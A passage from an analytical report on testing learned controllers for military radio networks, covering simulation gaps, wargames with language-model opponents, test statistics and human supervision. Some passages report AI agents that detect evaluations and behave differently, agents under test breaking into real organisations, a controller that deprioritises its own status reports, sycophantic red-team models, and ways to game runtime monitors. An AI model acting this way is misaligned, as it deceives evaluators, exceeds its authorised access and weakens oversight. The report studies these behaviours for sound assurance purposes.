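| BBA | Simple rule based on how much video the viewer has in store | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | Policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious hand-written planner | 0.12% | 16.01 |

Pensieve's designers reported that it beat BBA and both hand-written planners. On Puffer, its picture quality was worse than BBA's. It stalled slightly less, but the difference was within the margin of error.

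The result for Fugu is more striking because it compares two copies of one design. In a preprint of the same study, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) trained a second copy in an emulator that replayed recordings of American broadband connections. On the real internet, this copy did far worse than the one trained on live data, and worse than every other program in the trial. No one could have predicted the real ranking from the emulator results, in which Pensieve stalled least.

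Yan and colleagues think that the recordings of real connections used in the simulator left out much of the internet's variability, including rare extremes. Better recordings may not be enough. When the group retrained one of the programs on recordings from Puffer itself, the program's results hardly changed. A record of past speeds also doesn't show how the size of the piece a program requests affects the connection's speed.

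Fugu did well in the trial with a learned part, so the trial does not show that learning fails on real networks. That part only predicts how long a piece of video will take to arrive, which the server can check seconds later, and a hand-written planner chooses the video quality. Pensieve also had less information than the others about the quality of upcoming video, and it did reduce stalls on slow connections, though with somewhat lower picture quality. An army would find Fugu's method hard to copy because it depends on data from ordinary use, and in peacetime nobody can collect data from a network that a real enemy is jamming.

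More recent studies also find large gaps, though none of them tests a controller for a tactical network. In *CALF* (2026), researchers trained software to balance a pole on a cart while communicating over a network. Over poor real Wi-Fi, software trained with simulated network faults averaged 378 out of a possible 500, which was 20.6% below its score in a clean simulation. Software trained without those faults lost almost four times as much, which implies a drop of about 81%. The gap shrank because the designers knew which faults to simulate. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that an agent trained in simulation failed almost completely on a real test platform for connected devices.

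*Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for learned control of traffic lights, divides the gap between simulation and reality into four parts, which carry over easily to radio. An observation gap arises if the radio measures interference later than the simulator assumed, and an action gap if it takes longer to carry out a command. A transition gap arises if the surroundings respond differently, for instance because a hill blocks more of the signal. A reward gap arises if the unit needs something other than what the designers scored. In the traffic tests, the loss of performance depended on the details of each gap and on the road network, so the type of gap alone wasn't enough to predict it.

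A common defence is to train on many versions of the simulator. Let ξ stand for settings that the designers are unsure of, such as the strength of noise or the length of delays. Training then looks for the policy π with the best average reward J over the whole range of ξ:

max over π of E[J(π, ξ)]

Randomised training helps with errors that somebody has thought of and can put a range on. In *Sim2Signal*, methods that estimated the specific difference between simulation and deployment usually recovered more reliably than randomised training. For radios, that is a reason to measure retuning times and signal loss in the field before adding more random variation.

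*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in civilian mobile networks, warns that even detailed simulators and digital twins may not fully capture randomness, hidden information, changing conditions, the quirks of particular equipment, or how control loops affect each other. The survey measures the gap between simulation and reality by comparing the policy trained in simulation with the best possible policy, both on the real network. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so researchers use the strongest available alternative. An army should do the same, because it needs to know whether the controller beats the protocol in the field, which it could do even after losing a fifth of its simulated performance.

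Training and testing on the same simulator hides its errors. Write the simulated score of a policy π as

S(π) = R(π) + e(π),

where R is its real score and e is the simulator's error for that policy. Training searches for the highest S, so it favors policies for which the simulator is too generous. A test on the same simulator then adds the same error again.

For example, suppose the simulator treats a change of channel as instantaneous, while the real radio needs 20 milliseconds to retune. One policy changes channel every 50 milliseconds and delivers 98% of its traffic in simulation, because it escapes the jammer quickly. Another changes every 500 milliseconds and delivers 95%. Training will settle on the faster policy. On the real radio, that policy loses 20 milliseconds out of every 50 and delivers about 59%, while the slower one delivers about 91%. Running the simulation a million more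 times would still give 98%. An emulator with real radios in it would reveal the mistake within a minute. A second simulator might also reveal it, if its builders hadn't made the same assumption.

Armed forces have a formal process for deciding when to trust a model. The American defence department divides it into verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the software correctly implements its design. Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a particular purpose. A simulator that is good enough for training signals officers may therefore not be acceptable as evidence for fielding a controller.

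These steps are easy to confuse. *On the Evaluation of Military Simulations* (Golling, Koch and colleagues, 2020) proposes functional correctness as one of its criteria, meaning that a simulation gives correct results, with the precision needed, as its conceptual model defines them. The simulator with instant retuning would meet this criterion because it computes what its designers specified. Only a comparison with real radios would show that the specification was wrong.

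To validate the model for the river crossing, engineers would state the largest acceptable error in advance, use the model to predict the results of a field trial that nobody used to build it, and compare its predictions with the results. Engineers normally validate a model with people operating the radios, but a learned controller may operate them quite differently. If the engineers checked the model at two channel changes per second and the controller makes 20, their validation doesn't cover what the controller does. They should therefore repeat part of the validation after training, under the conditions the finished controller creates.

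### Scenarios that nobody wrote

A controller can pass every run in an accurate simulator and still fail in a combination of conditions that was never tested. Suppose the designers list five kinds of terrain, six kinds of jammer, three levels of traffic, four network sizes, four patterns of lost radios and three kinds of weather. These make 4,320 combinations. If only one of them makes the controller fail, 1,000 runs with random combinations have a 21% chance of including it. Any two of these factors have at most 30 combinations, so the same runs would almost certainly include all of them. This much testing is therefore likely to find a failure that needs two conditions at once, but likely to miss one that needs six.

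The larger problem is the situations missing from the list, such as a column of refugees whose phones fill the band, or a friendly jammer that nobody mentioned to the signals staff. Black and Darken (2024), of the Naval Postgraduate School, quote the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would not occur to him". They hope that AI players with their own goals could help overcome this limit, because such players need not share the habits of military planners.

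That hope seems reasonable for new combinations of known moves, such as those that beat the Go program. But a trained red side can only use moves that the simulator allows, and training will not produce refugees if the simulator has none.

An enemy also affects how often each scenario occurs. Suppose the controller delivers 99% of urgent orders in 19 scenarios and 40% in the twentieth. Its average is 96%, above the pass mark of 95%. If the enemy can bring about the twentieth scenario, for instance by jamming the satellite and the drone relay together, the battalion should expect only 40% of its urgent orders to arrive. An average over scenarios predicts performance only if the scenarios occur in the same proportions in war as in the test, and an enemy has good reason to prevent that. Testers should therefore report the worst scenario an enemy could create and the resources the enemy would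 need to create it.

### Language models as the enemy

How much a pass shows also depends on who played the red side. Language models are attractive for the role because the best human players are often overbooked and expensive to fly in, according to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*. The paper suggests training models to represent different stakeholders. How well such a model would imitate an enemy is much less certain.

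Models seem better at telling a plausible story than at following the rules of a game. On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held a pilot called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, in which AI first played a complete wargame by itself. According to the Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the narrative held together well, but there were "critical procedural failures". In later phases people and AI worked together, and the AI followed the rules much better once the staff had rewritten them in a structured format. Rule-breaking would be serious in a network test. If the model moved a jammer across a mountain in ten minutes, the testers could learn nothing about the controller from the resulting attack. A sensible design would have the simulator enforce the physics and the model choose among the moves that are physically possible.

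George Mason University's National Security Institute tested realism in a game held the same month. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, in which 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage and covert underwater operations. This divided the NATO players, with some wanting to press on and others urging restraint.

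The model put effective pressure on the human players but was less convincing as an imitation of Russia. Experts on Russia found it too measured. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons or acted out of proportion, and its plans ran without the delays and corruption that hamper the real Russian state. It also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on gas shipments that Russia doesn't make. Some players felt that the pressure rose whatever NATO did. Wolfe attributes part of the model's caution to the prompt, which penalised escalation, and concludes that the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently hard to validate. The model was old by the time of the report. A newer one might get the gas trade right, but its imitation of the Kremlin would be no easier to check.

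*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises earlier research that compared language models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behaviour changed with the framing of the scenario but did not reflect meaningful differences between opponents. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but so did the human participants, who fell somewhere in the middle of the models' range.

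How aggressively a model plays seems to depend heavily on which model it is and how the game is set up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the decisions that models made. One game against a model therefore shows only one of the many ways it might have played. Testers who use a model as the red side should vary the wording and repeat the game many times. They should not treat the share of games in which it attacks the satellite as the probability that an enemy would.

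*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, last revised in October 2025, is more optimistic about ability. It argues that AI systems are rapidly approaching human experts at strategic planning and will eventually surpass them. But its first version, from September, lists several hazards. One is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. This is particularly harmful when a model plays the red side, because it may confirm the assumptions that the testers wanted it to attack. Matlin and colleagues add that models have trouble staying coherent over long games and become unreliable in unfamiliar situations. A battalion's river crossing is a tactical problem, and they consider language models less useful at that level, where the experience of the players and the comments of experts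 often matter more than who wins.

Panda and Reddie, two specialists in nuclear wargaming, make a more basic objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about the people who would fight the war. They would rather use models to write scenarios, help human players think through an enemy's options, and search the notes afterwards. Future enemies will use AI as well, as a supporter of these games could reply, but an enemy would use a different model with different instructions, and its jammer would more likely run on a trained policy of the kind that can learn how a radio behaves than on a language model.

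Testers can also measure the strength of a red side, whoever plays it. They could plant ten known flaws in copies of the controller, such as always returning to the same channel, and count how many the red side finds. If it finds six, it probably misses a good share of the real flaws too, so a pass against it should count for less. The method works only for flaws that resemble the planted ones, but it gives testers a measurement instead of an impression that the red side played well.

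### How many clean runs are enough

Even with a perfect simulator and a brilliant red side, a clean record can be luck. Suppose each decision fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* decisions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. One failure in the same number of trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

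A controller that makes 3,000 decisions without a failure in testing could still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If it makes ten decisions a second, or 864,000 a day, it could fail up to 864 times a day. To bound failures at one a day, testers need 3 × 864,000, or about 2.6 million, decisions without a failure.

Whether 864 failures a day matter depends on what counts as a failure. Few people would notice 864 packets sent through the wrong neighbour, because radio links lose packets all the time, but even one failure a day that reveals the headquarters is far too many. The bound is useful only after somebody has defined the harmful failures and made sure that the logs would record them.

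Collecting 2.6 million decisions is easy. At ten a second, it takes three days, or 18 four-hour river crossings. But the decisions aren't independent. Within one crossing, the controller faces the same jammer on the same hill, so a decision that works at noon will probably work a second later. The 12 radios don't provide 12 independent tests either if they all run the same policy against the same jammer.

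In the extreme case, the controller either handles a whole crossing or fails in it. The 18 clean crossings then count as 18 trials, not 2.6 million, and the bound is a failure in 15% of crossings. (The shortcut 3/*n* gives 17%, because it is slightly too high for small *n*.) In less extreme cases, a common approximation divides the number of decisions by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of decisions in each run and ρ is the correlation between them. Here *m* is 144,000. If ρ is only 0.001, the divisor is about 145, and the same test allows up to 145 failures a day instead of one.

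Running more crossings therefore helps much more than running longer ones. Showing that the controller fails in fewer than one crossing in 1,000 takes about 3,000 crossings without a failure, each with a new jammer, terrain and traffic pattern. That would take 500 days in a real-time emulator. A simulator that runs 100 times faster could do it in five days, but its errors would affect the result.

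The count also has to start again whenever the controller changes. If a supplier retrains after every failure and resubmits, a bad controller may eventually pass by chance. If each version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will pass. An army can guard against this by keeping some scenarios secret and using them only once.

Comparing two controllers takes a lot of data. Only 4% of the streams in the Puffer trial stalled. Even with at least 2.5 years of video for each program, Yan and colleagues could estimate its stalling rate only to within 13 to 21%. With a year of video per program, they could not have detected a 20% improvement with 95% confidence. Earlier studies had claimed gains of about that size or smaller after hours or days of testing. Tests of tactical controllers that compare averages over a few dozen runs have the same problem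 if the events that matter are rare.

### Differences between test and use

A frozen policy stays the same when it moves from the laboratory to the field, but nearly everything around it changes. Antennas break, a software update slows the processor, and soldiers use the radios in ways the test didn't include. *Position* (2026) gives similar reasons for letting policies keep learning after deployment: the real surroundings differ from the simulator, new events appear, hardware wears out, and use reveals that the simulated task wasn't quite the one people wanted done.

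Updating the controller in the field would help with wear and slow change, but each update would make the earlier test results less relevant. An army could compromise by collecting data from the field, retraining a copy at a base, and testing the copy before release. It is unclear how often it would need to do so. On the video-streaming service Puffer, Yan and colleagues found no significant difference in August between a predictor trained in February and one retrained every day, but the viewers weren't trying to defeat the predictor.

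A language-model agent can recognise that it is in a test, a problem that simpler policies don't have in the same form. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test transcript as the likelier test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model can recognise a test network by its invented unit names, tidy faults and lack of routine traffic.

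Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found internal signals linked to test awareness in several models and adjusted them. This changed the models' willingness to carry out harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. So an agent that recognises a test might be more or less careful than usual. Neither study involved agents that run networks. For a military agent, the practical remedy is to build tests from recorded live traffic and real unit names, then check whether the agent's behaviour changes when it starts real work.

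An agent under test can also reach live systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, and in the same month OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. An army testing an agent that controls network equipment should therefore keep the test network physically separate from the live one.

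### What wargames do well, and what only the field can test

All five assumptions concern what a pass shows. A failure is much stronger evidence. If an order arrives late because drone video filled the satellite queue, and real radios could behave that way, the battalion has found a fault, even if nobody knows how often it would occur. Wargames are therefore most useful when the testers try to break the controller. If they find no faults, they should check how hard the red side tried.

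Wargames and simulations are also good for comparing options, because some errors affect both sides equally. If the simulator underestimates how quickly signals fade, the controller and the protocol will both look better than they should, but their ranking may still be correct. However, a controller trained on the same simulator may have learned to exploit its errors, which the protocol had no chance to do. The comparison is fairer on a simulator that wasn't used to develop either of them.

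A simulated wargame is hardest to replace when it is used to expose unclear authority, as the Army's AI tabletop exercise did. In the river crossing, players would soon discover whether the signals officer may silence the battalion commander's radio, and who decides if the two disagree. Such findings don't depend on the accuracy of the radio model. A game can also change people's minds without predicting a war. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and contributed to a shift in policy away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

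Evidence about the real network has to be gathered on that network, and the safest way to do this is a staged release. In the first stage, the controller receives live data and records what it would do, while the protocol still runs the network. This reveals crashes, slow decisions and inputs that never occurred in training, at almost no risk. It can't show what would have happened if the controller had acted, because the live data don't respond to the controller's choices, just as a recorded jammer can't react to a change of channel.

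Next, one unit lets the controller handle routine traffic during exercises. Each hour, the unit should choose at random between the controller and the protocol, much as Puffer assigned its viewers, so that an easy afternoon doesn't favor either one. Later stages add urgent orders, more units, and a red side that has had weeks to study the controller. Each stage needs its own pass mark and stopping rule.

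The calculation for clean runs also applies here. Ten units that each complete 30 days without a serious failure provide 300 unit-days, which puts the upper bound on the rate of serious failures at about one per 100 unit-days. The bound is weaker if all ten units train on the same range against the same jammer. This evidence is modest, but it comes from real radios and soldiers, and each stage adds to it as long as the controller stays the same.

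Staged release can't test a controller against a real enemy, so the first weeks of fighting are in effect another stage of testing. An army should plan them that way and collect the logs each night to find out which of the five assumptions was wrong.

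## Acting without a human in the loop

If the first weeks of fighting are still partly a test of the controller, someone needs to be able to step in when it goes wrong. They can do so only if the decision can wait long enough for a person to act and instructions still reach the radios.

### Four degrees of control

The terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" describe a whole system, but a signals officer may approve one kind of network decision and never see another. A more exact description covers, for each kind of decision, what the person does and what happens if the person doesn't answer.

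| Degree of control | What the person does | If the person doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Says yes before each action | The controller does nothing |
| Veto | Can say no before an action or stop it while it runs | The controller goes ahead |
| Limits in advance | Decides before the mission what the controller may do | The controller acts within the limits |
| Review afterwards | Reads the log, then changes the limits or the software | The controller carries on as before |

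A human is in the loop when the controller needs their approval to act, and on the loop when they can veto its actions. When the human is out of the loop, people can control the controller only through limits and review, though these still let them decide a good deal.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, explains that the Patriot air-defence system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. A distracted operator can therefore cause a missed shot in semi-automatic mode or an unwanted one in automatic mode.

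Approving or vetoing a decision takes time. Let *h* be the time a person takes to decide, and *c* the time for messages to reach the person and come back. Approval works only if *h* + *c* is shorter than the time the decision can wait, and a veto only if it is shorter than the time until the harm is irreversible. Limits and review don't have to meet either condition, so they are the only kinds of control available for the fastest decisions.

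### Three hard cases

A radio that hops 100 times a second spends ten milliseconds on each channel, so nobody can approve or veto individual hops. People can still decide which channels the radio may use, cap how predictable it may become, and order it back to a fixed plan. Each limit has a drawback. For example, if a commander reserves four of 16 channels for medical evacuation, a radio that hops at random among the other 12 will land on the channel being jammed on 8.3% of hops instead of 6.25%, provided that the jammer targets one channel at a time and avoids the reserved ones.

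Cutting off a unit thought to be compromised is slower and more dangerous. Suppose the software flags a company's radio as captured because it is sending odd routing messages. The enemy may be reading the battalion's traffic if the alarm is right, but if it is wrong, cutting off the radio leaves the company without contact in the middle of a battle. Most such alarms will probably be wrong, because captures are rare. If one radio in 1,000 is compromised, and the detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of healthy radios, it will flag about ten healthy radios for every compromised one.

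A person who can contact the company by another route and ask for a code word is very useful here, and the check may take only a minute or two. Meanwhile, the controller could take reversible steps, such as ignoring the radio's routing messages and withholding sensitive traffic, and leave a person to approve disconnecting it completely. The commander has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. An enemy who can provoke false alarms could otherwise make the battalion disconnect its own companies.

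A controller that delays a fire order to save bandwidth can be making a consequential decision, even if it only puts another message first. On a link of 16 kilobits per second, a drone picture of 150 kilobytes takes 75 seconds to send. A fire order of 2 kilobits would take an eighth of a second, but if it comes second it has to wait for the whole picture. Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026) puts the time from detecting a low-flying cruise missile to intercepting it at 60 to 90 seconds. Its author runs the secure-communications business of Cubic Defense, which profits from such urgency. But even if the true time is twice as long, the picture would use up around half of it.

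Common safeguards for weapons don't prevent a network controller from causing deaths. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the report of a NATO research workshop, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) suggest giving a human the final say on lethal decisions, or physically separating the lethal part of a system from the part that learning software controls. A network controller can satisfy both rules because it doesn't control the weapon, but it can still get people killed by delaying an order to fire or to cease fire.

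The better remedy is to limit the controller so that fire and cease-fire orders always go first, even if the radio has to interrupt a transmission. This delays the drone operator by an eighth of a second. The limit is much harder to write when sending the order would break radio silence and reveal the headquarters, or when two fire orders compete for one link. A commander should set the priorities for these cases before the mission, because otherwise the controller's reward will determine them. This applies whatever legal duties of human judgement govern the firing itself.

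### How much one person can check

Fifty nodes that each make one decision a second make 180,000 decisions an hour. A person who checks one every ten seconds can check 360 of them an hour, or 0.2%. Approving every decision would take 500 people working without a break. If one person did this alone, 2,994 decisions would be waiting after the first minute, and the last of them would wait more than eight hours.

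Checking a small random sample of decisions is still useful for finding persistent faults. If one node in 50 constantly makes bad decisions, each check has a one-in-50 chance of landing on it, so a person will find it after about eight minutes on average. But a single harmful decision has a 0.2% chance of being inspected, and by then the radio has already carried it out.

Software can also flag unusual decisions for a person to review. If it flags one in 500, the person can review every flag. But an attack makes unusual decisions more common, and if there are ten times as many flags, the person can review only a tenth of them. The filter alone would check most decisions, so an army would have to test it as carefully as the controller.

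A more promising approach is to have people approve fewer, larger decisions. An officer who approves a frequency plan every ten minutes makes six decisions an hour and has time to think about each one. This gives her real control over the plan but not over the individual frequency hops, so an army would greatly overstate her control by saying that "a human approves the network's decisions."

### When the supervisor's link fails

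A supervisor's link to a network controller runs over the network that the controller manages, so whatever breaks the network tends to break the supervision too. Supervisors of factories and power stations usually don't have this problem.

Average link availability overstates how often a supervisor can reach the controller when it needs correcting, because heavy jamming both cuts the link and makes the controller more likely to need correction. Suppose that over 1,000 hours the link is down for 20 and the controller needs correcting for 10. If the two were unrelated, the supervisor could expect to be cut off for about 12 minutes of those 10 hours. If six of the 10 hours fall while the link is down, the supervisor has contact 98% of the time overall but only 40% of the time when the controller needs correcting.

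The controller can also weaken its own supervision without anyone intending it. Status reports compete with other traffic, and a controller rewarded for delivering users' data may learn to send the reports last. Full reporting would take up much of a slow link in any case. If each of 50 nodes made one decision per second and described it in 200 bits, the reports would use 10 kilobits per second, nearly two thirds of a 16-kilobit-per-second link, even before any node relayed them.

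A NATO research group designed software agents to fight malware on military vehicles, ships and drones. In the group's report, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) say that a remote controller, human or automated, should be able to observe, direct and modify everything an agent does, but concede that such control is "often impossible" because the enemy is jamming or the unit has to keep radio silence. The agent must therefore be able to plan and carry out most or all of its actions alone.

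They also admit that the agent may "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or destroy data, and they weigh this against the death and destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. Their main safeguard is that the agent may take destructive action only on the computer where it resides, under rules of engagement. This limit suits defence against malware but is less suited to a network controller, because a radio that changes its own power or channel immediately affects its neighbours.

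A link that seems to work may be worse than one that has failed. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, notes that sophisticated malware may begin by degrading or faking a system's communications with its monitoring centre. Faked communications would make a compromised network look healthy to the supervisor. An enemy who could imitate the supervisor might also order the controller to shut down. Any channel for overriding the controller therefore needs strong authentication that works even on a slow, unreliable link.

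Humans could supervise the controller over a separate channel, such as a slow long-range radio that the controller can't reconfigure. The channel needs little capacity, because a command like "stop changing frequencies" fits into a few dozen bits. An enemy can jam this channel too, but would have to find it and use power to jam it. Each unit could also have a local supervisor with a physical switch. That person needs no link, but sees only one node and may switch off a relay that three other companies depend on.

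### The view that approval makes a network less safe

Some engineers argue that requiring human approval would endanger the people who use the network. Kott says attackers can take control of a car at speed or a plane in the air, and that waiting for a human response team "will not do" when a response has to come within seconds or less. He has spent years designing autonomous agents, so he has a stake in the answer, but his argument doesn't depend on his authority.

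If a jammer moves to the network's new channel every 30 seconds, a controller that needs one second to escape keeps the network working 97% of the time. If a person has to approve each move and takes ten seconds, the figure falls to 67%. Against a jammer that moves every ten seconds, the controller acting alone keeps the network working 90% of the time, but a network that waits for approval never works, because each approval arrives just as the jammer moves again.

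Requiring approval also gives the enemy a new target, the supervisor's link. If the controller can't change settings without approval, jamming that link alone freezes all the other radios in their current settings, which the enemy can then attack at leisure. An approver who sees hundreds of sensible requests an hour may also soon approve them all without reading them, and the unit would then still have the delay but no human check on the controller.

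People can also overrule software that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

These arguments are persuasive for fast decisions that the network can undo, but not for all of them. Let *q* be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *k* the share of those that a person would catch, *H* the harm each one does, and *D* the average cost of making every action wait. Leaving aside good actions that the person wrongly refuses, approval is worth having if

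*q* × *k* × *H* > *D*.

For the compromised-radio alarms, *q* is about 0.91. With *k* at 0.8, approval is worth requiring once a wrongful cut does about 1.4 times as much harm as the wait. If one in 1,000 routing decisions is harmful, a bad decision would have to do 1,250 times as much harm as the wait. It is therefore consistent for an army to require approval before the network cuts off a company but forbid it for a change of channel. The balance also depends on the danger, as in the Army's proposed "risk continuum".

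### Too much trust and too little

A veto helps only if the person holding it notices the error. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how easily software changes people's minds. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to label each pictured aircraft friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

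People least familiar with AI changed their answer after AI advice 19% of the time, compared with 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. The study measured how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong, and it compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned. But if the pattern holds for soldiers, a one-day introduction to a learned controller could leave a signaller more easily swayed than no introduction would.

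Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets also had more background in AI and took the test in 2025, three years after the public.

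The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This is not a strong argument against human approval, because it doesn't show how often people overrule good software. The figure seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included it, and the study counts 516, which is nearly all of them.

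Neither experiment tested the mistake that a network supervisor is most likely to make, which is to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. The signals officer in the river-crossing game made this mistake when she saw that 97% of packets were getting through and left the controller in charge. Better software may make the mistake more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors from relying too much on automation when its accuracy was always high than when it varied.

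### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, or two of 11 by Hawley's count. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence department, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

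The board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and said it suited heavy missile attacks, but the crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. If each flight counts as one chance of a mistake, two errors give a rate of about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in most tests.

The Tornado's crew died partly because the Patriot crew had so little time and information to decide whether to veto the engagement. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the Defense Science Board noted that a battery could be "very much alone". Caplin (2004), a British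 defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and listed a failure in the Tornado's own identification equipment among the factors.

The F-18 was shot down despite a safeguard that commanders had added after the loss of the Tornado. Hawley explains that they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before a launch. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but standby was all that had kept the system from firing automatically, and the first available launcher fired.

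The same could happen with a network. A signals officer who brings a relay back from standby may expect it to wait for instructions, but a controller in automatic mode could move half the battalion's traffic onto it within a second. Her screen should therefore show what the controller will do next if nobody acts, as well as what it is doing now.

The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control. This is sound advice when the crew has a minute to decide and errors are fatal, but it would do little for a frequency hop. It also helps only if the operators have kept the skills to use that control.

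### Lost skills and borrowed networks

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing after the war, which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". The briefing attributed this to the emphasis in training, not to automation. But a learned controller would also take away practice, and signallers who never assign frequencies by hand will forget how to do it under pressure.

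A reliable controller makes this harder to avoid. If it needs a human to take over once in 500 hours, someone who works eight-hour shifts will have to do so about once in 62 shifts. Hawley quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

A force can also come to depend on a network it doesn't control. On 24 July 2025, SpaceX's satellite internet service Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. The company attributed the outage to a failure of internal software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front and that units had flown combat missions without video, Reuters reported. He called for more varied means of communication.

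Nothing published suggests that a learned controller caused the outage. The outage is relevant here because Ukrainian officers had none of the four degrees of control over the software that failed. They couldn't approve its actions, veto them or set its limits, and any review afterwards was left to the company. They could control how much they relied on the software, but they had to decide that before the outage.

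### Runtime assurance, step by step

Simpler software might be able to monitor a controller's decisions when people can't watch every one. Belter and Głąbowski trace this approach, known as runtime assurance, to the Simplex design, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when behaviour becomes unsafe. In a radio network, runtime assurance would work in four steps.

1. A monitor measures something that matters, such as how long urgent orders wait in the queue.
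2. It compares the measurement with a limit, allowing for the time that a switch will take.
3. If the limit is in danger, it takes control away from the learned controller.
4. A hand-written backup protocol runs the network until a person, or a fixed rule, allows the learned controller to return.

The allowance for time is easy to get wrong. Let *L* be the limit, *g* how fast the measurement is growing, and *t* the total time to detect the trouble, switch over and let the backup find its routes. The monitor has to switch when the measurement reaches

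*L* − *g* × *t*.

If urgent orders may wait 60 seconds at most, the wait is growing by two seconds every second, and switching to the backup protocol takes 20 seconds in all, the monitor has to act by the time the wait reaches 20 seconds. If it acts only at 60, the wait will reach 100 seconds before the backup takes effect. But an early trigger causes more false alarms, and an enemy who learns the threshold can jam just hard enough to force the network onto the weaker backup.

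Simplex began with single machines, and Belter and Głąbowski warn that it doesn't carry over directly to networks, where many controllers act on shared resources at different speeds. They mention a distributed version in which every agent has its own monitor and the safety of the whole follows from guarantees about the parts. Those guarantees are hard to give in a radio network, because a monitor on one node can detect that its own queue is short but not that the orders it passed on are stuck two hops away. The monitors could also conflict with one another and with the controllers.

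The backup also has limits. Engineers can test it thoroughly by itself, but in use it starts from whatever state the learned controller leaves behind, perhaps with half the radios on unplanned channels. And if an army adopted the learned controller because the old protocol couldn't cope with jamming, switching back during heavy jamming means running the network on the less suitable software. Runtime assurance is therefore more convincing as protection against controller faults in ordinary conditions than against enemy action.

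### Limits, fallback plans and practice

Limits set before the mission keep working when every link is down, which makes them the most dependable form of human control over a tactical network. They can specify which channels the software may use, its maximum transmit power, the order in which it sends urgent messages, and how many radios it may isolate without human approval. They can also expire. For example, a commander might set looser limits for a four-hour river crossing, after which the stricter ones return automatically.

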